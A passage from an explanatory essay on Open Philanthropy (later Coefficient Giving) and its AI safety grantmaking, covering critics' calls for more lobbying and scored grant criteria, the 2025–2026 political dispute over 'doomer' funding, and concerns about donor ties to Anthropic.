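Other critics think the funder should have sought more political influence. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for stronger safety laws, complained that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought the field already had a dozen good ideas, but nobody to turn them into draft laws or persuade legislators to pass them. He blamed this partly on the grantmakers, most of whom had backgrounds closer to research than to politics.

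Open Philanthropy had refused to fund his group, so he was not a neutral judge. Its staff told him they respected the group's work on policy ideas but doubted its political skills. They said its lobbying record was better than they had first thought but still not strong enough. They also explained that gifts to lobbying organisations get less favourable tax treatment, so donor money for them is scarce. By then, the funder had found several other advocacy groups it considered better.

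Muehlhauser partly agreed about the need for advocacy. He wrote that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will, and that people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and often. But he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He expected most of the useful work to come from people who wrote standards, designed rules and advised officials out of public view.

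This criticism is stronger for the years after ChatGPT's release than for 2016 to 2019, when even experienced people in the field could not agree which policies would help. Funding a large lobbying campaign would have made little sense without a policy to lobby for. By 2023, Muehlhauser had a list of twelve tentative policy ideas, governments were asking for advice, and waiting for more research had become riskier.

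The head of the Center for AI Policy also objected to how funders made decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew in advance how judges would score them. A housing programme might receive up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Open Philanthropy published general criteria, such as an applicant's record and judgement, but weighed them "holistically" and gave him no scores. He argued that staff who do not write down how much each criterion counts may end up funding whatever they like.

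One grantmaker replied that applicants would learn to aim for a high score. If a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, for example, a group could arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and could still override the total score.

The critic admitted that funders get very little feedback in AI governance. A homelessness agency can check whether people are sleeping in the beds it paid for, and change its scoring if they are not. Open Philanthropy would have had no comparable way to discover that it had given too many points to research and too few to lobbying. A scoring system would have made its decisions more consistent and easier to question, but would not have shown that they were right.

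A simple standard form might have improved the early grants. It could have listed the intended result, the main way the grant could do harm, and a forecast that someone could check after three years. This would have made the thinly explained UCLA grant, for example, easier to evaluate now. Open Philanthropy made such forecasts for some grants, so the form would not have required a new approach to grantmaking.

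### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune. Sacks described it as a $1 billion effort by billionaires connected to effective altruism, and named Moskovitz among them. Raji, by contrast, had feared that the same network would protect the leading AI companies.

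Sacks was right that a few donors had paid for a large share of the work on catastrophic risk. But people also distrust AI because they worry about their jobs and privacy, and Open Philanthropy spent comparatively little on those subjects. The grantees also agreed with each other less than his theory requires. Berger and Oehlsen pointed out that they had funded both a group that found AI could help novices develop new pathogens and one that found it did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. They had also held an essay contest on AI risk and given the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged their views.

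In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) revived the argument about independence, this time centred on Anthropic. The following month, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety advocates were also moving openly into electoral politics. Campaign spending is easier for voters to recognise as an attempt to win power than a grant to a think tank is, but it also makes AI safety harder to present as a nonpartisan cause.

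Berger and Oehlsen had made bipartisan support one of their principles. Muehlhauser acknowledged, however, that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said his team recommended such work to other donors and that a shortage of good proposals, rather than money, was holding it back. One of his critics doubted this explanation, arguing that people on the right had little reason to develop proposals when the largest funder might not want them.

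The funder's approach is much more specific now than it was in 2016. It supports work to measure what advanced AI can do, to design technical and legal safeguards, and to train more people for the field. It no longer treats regulation mainly as a danger. Berger and Oehlsen praised proposals that would require large developers to adopt safety practices, including California's SB 53, which became law. In 2026 the funder also began looking for founders to start ambitious new safety projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* website tells them that "the world is not ready for transformative AI" and that nobody is responsible for some of the most important problems.

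Coefficient Giving has also become less dependent on one couple. Berger reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and more than doubled the amount from other donors. In September 2026 it was on course to give away about $2 billion that year, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In the interview, Berger admitted that the name "effective altruism" had "a lot of baggage at this point", as The Next Web noted, but he defended the movement's aim. He responded to the charge that such giving neglects American democratic institutions by saying that Coefficient does fund work in the United States, but that other donors already support the area comparatively well.

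More donors should make the funder less subject to the wishes of Tuna and Moskovitz, but may give critics a stronger argument that donors' financial interests influence its work. Semafor described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to become the two main channels for a new wave of Silicon Valley giving. In 2023 Levine could dismiss the idea that financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees, and Moskovitz could promise to give away his profits from Anthropic. If much of the money now comes from people whose fortunes depend on Anthropic, the funder will need stricter safeguards when it pays for research on that company or advice on regulating it.
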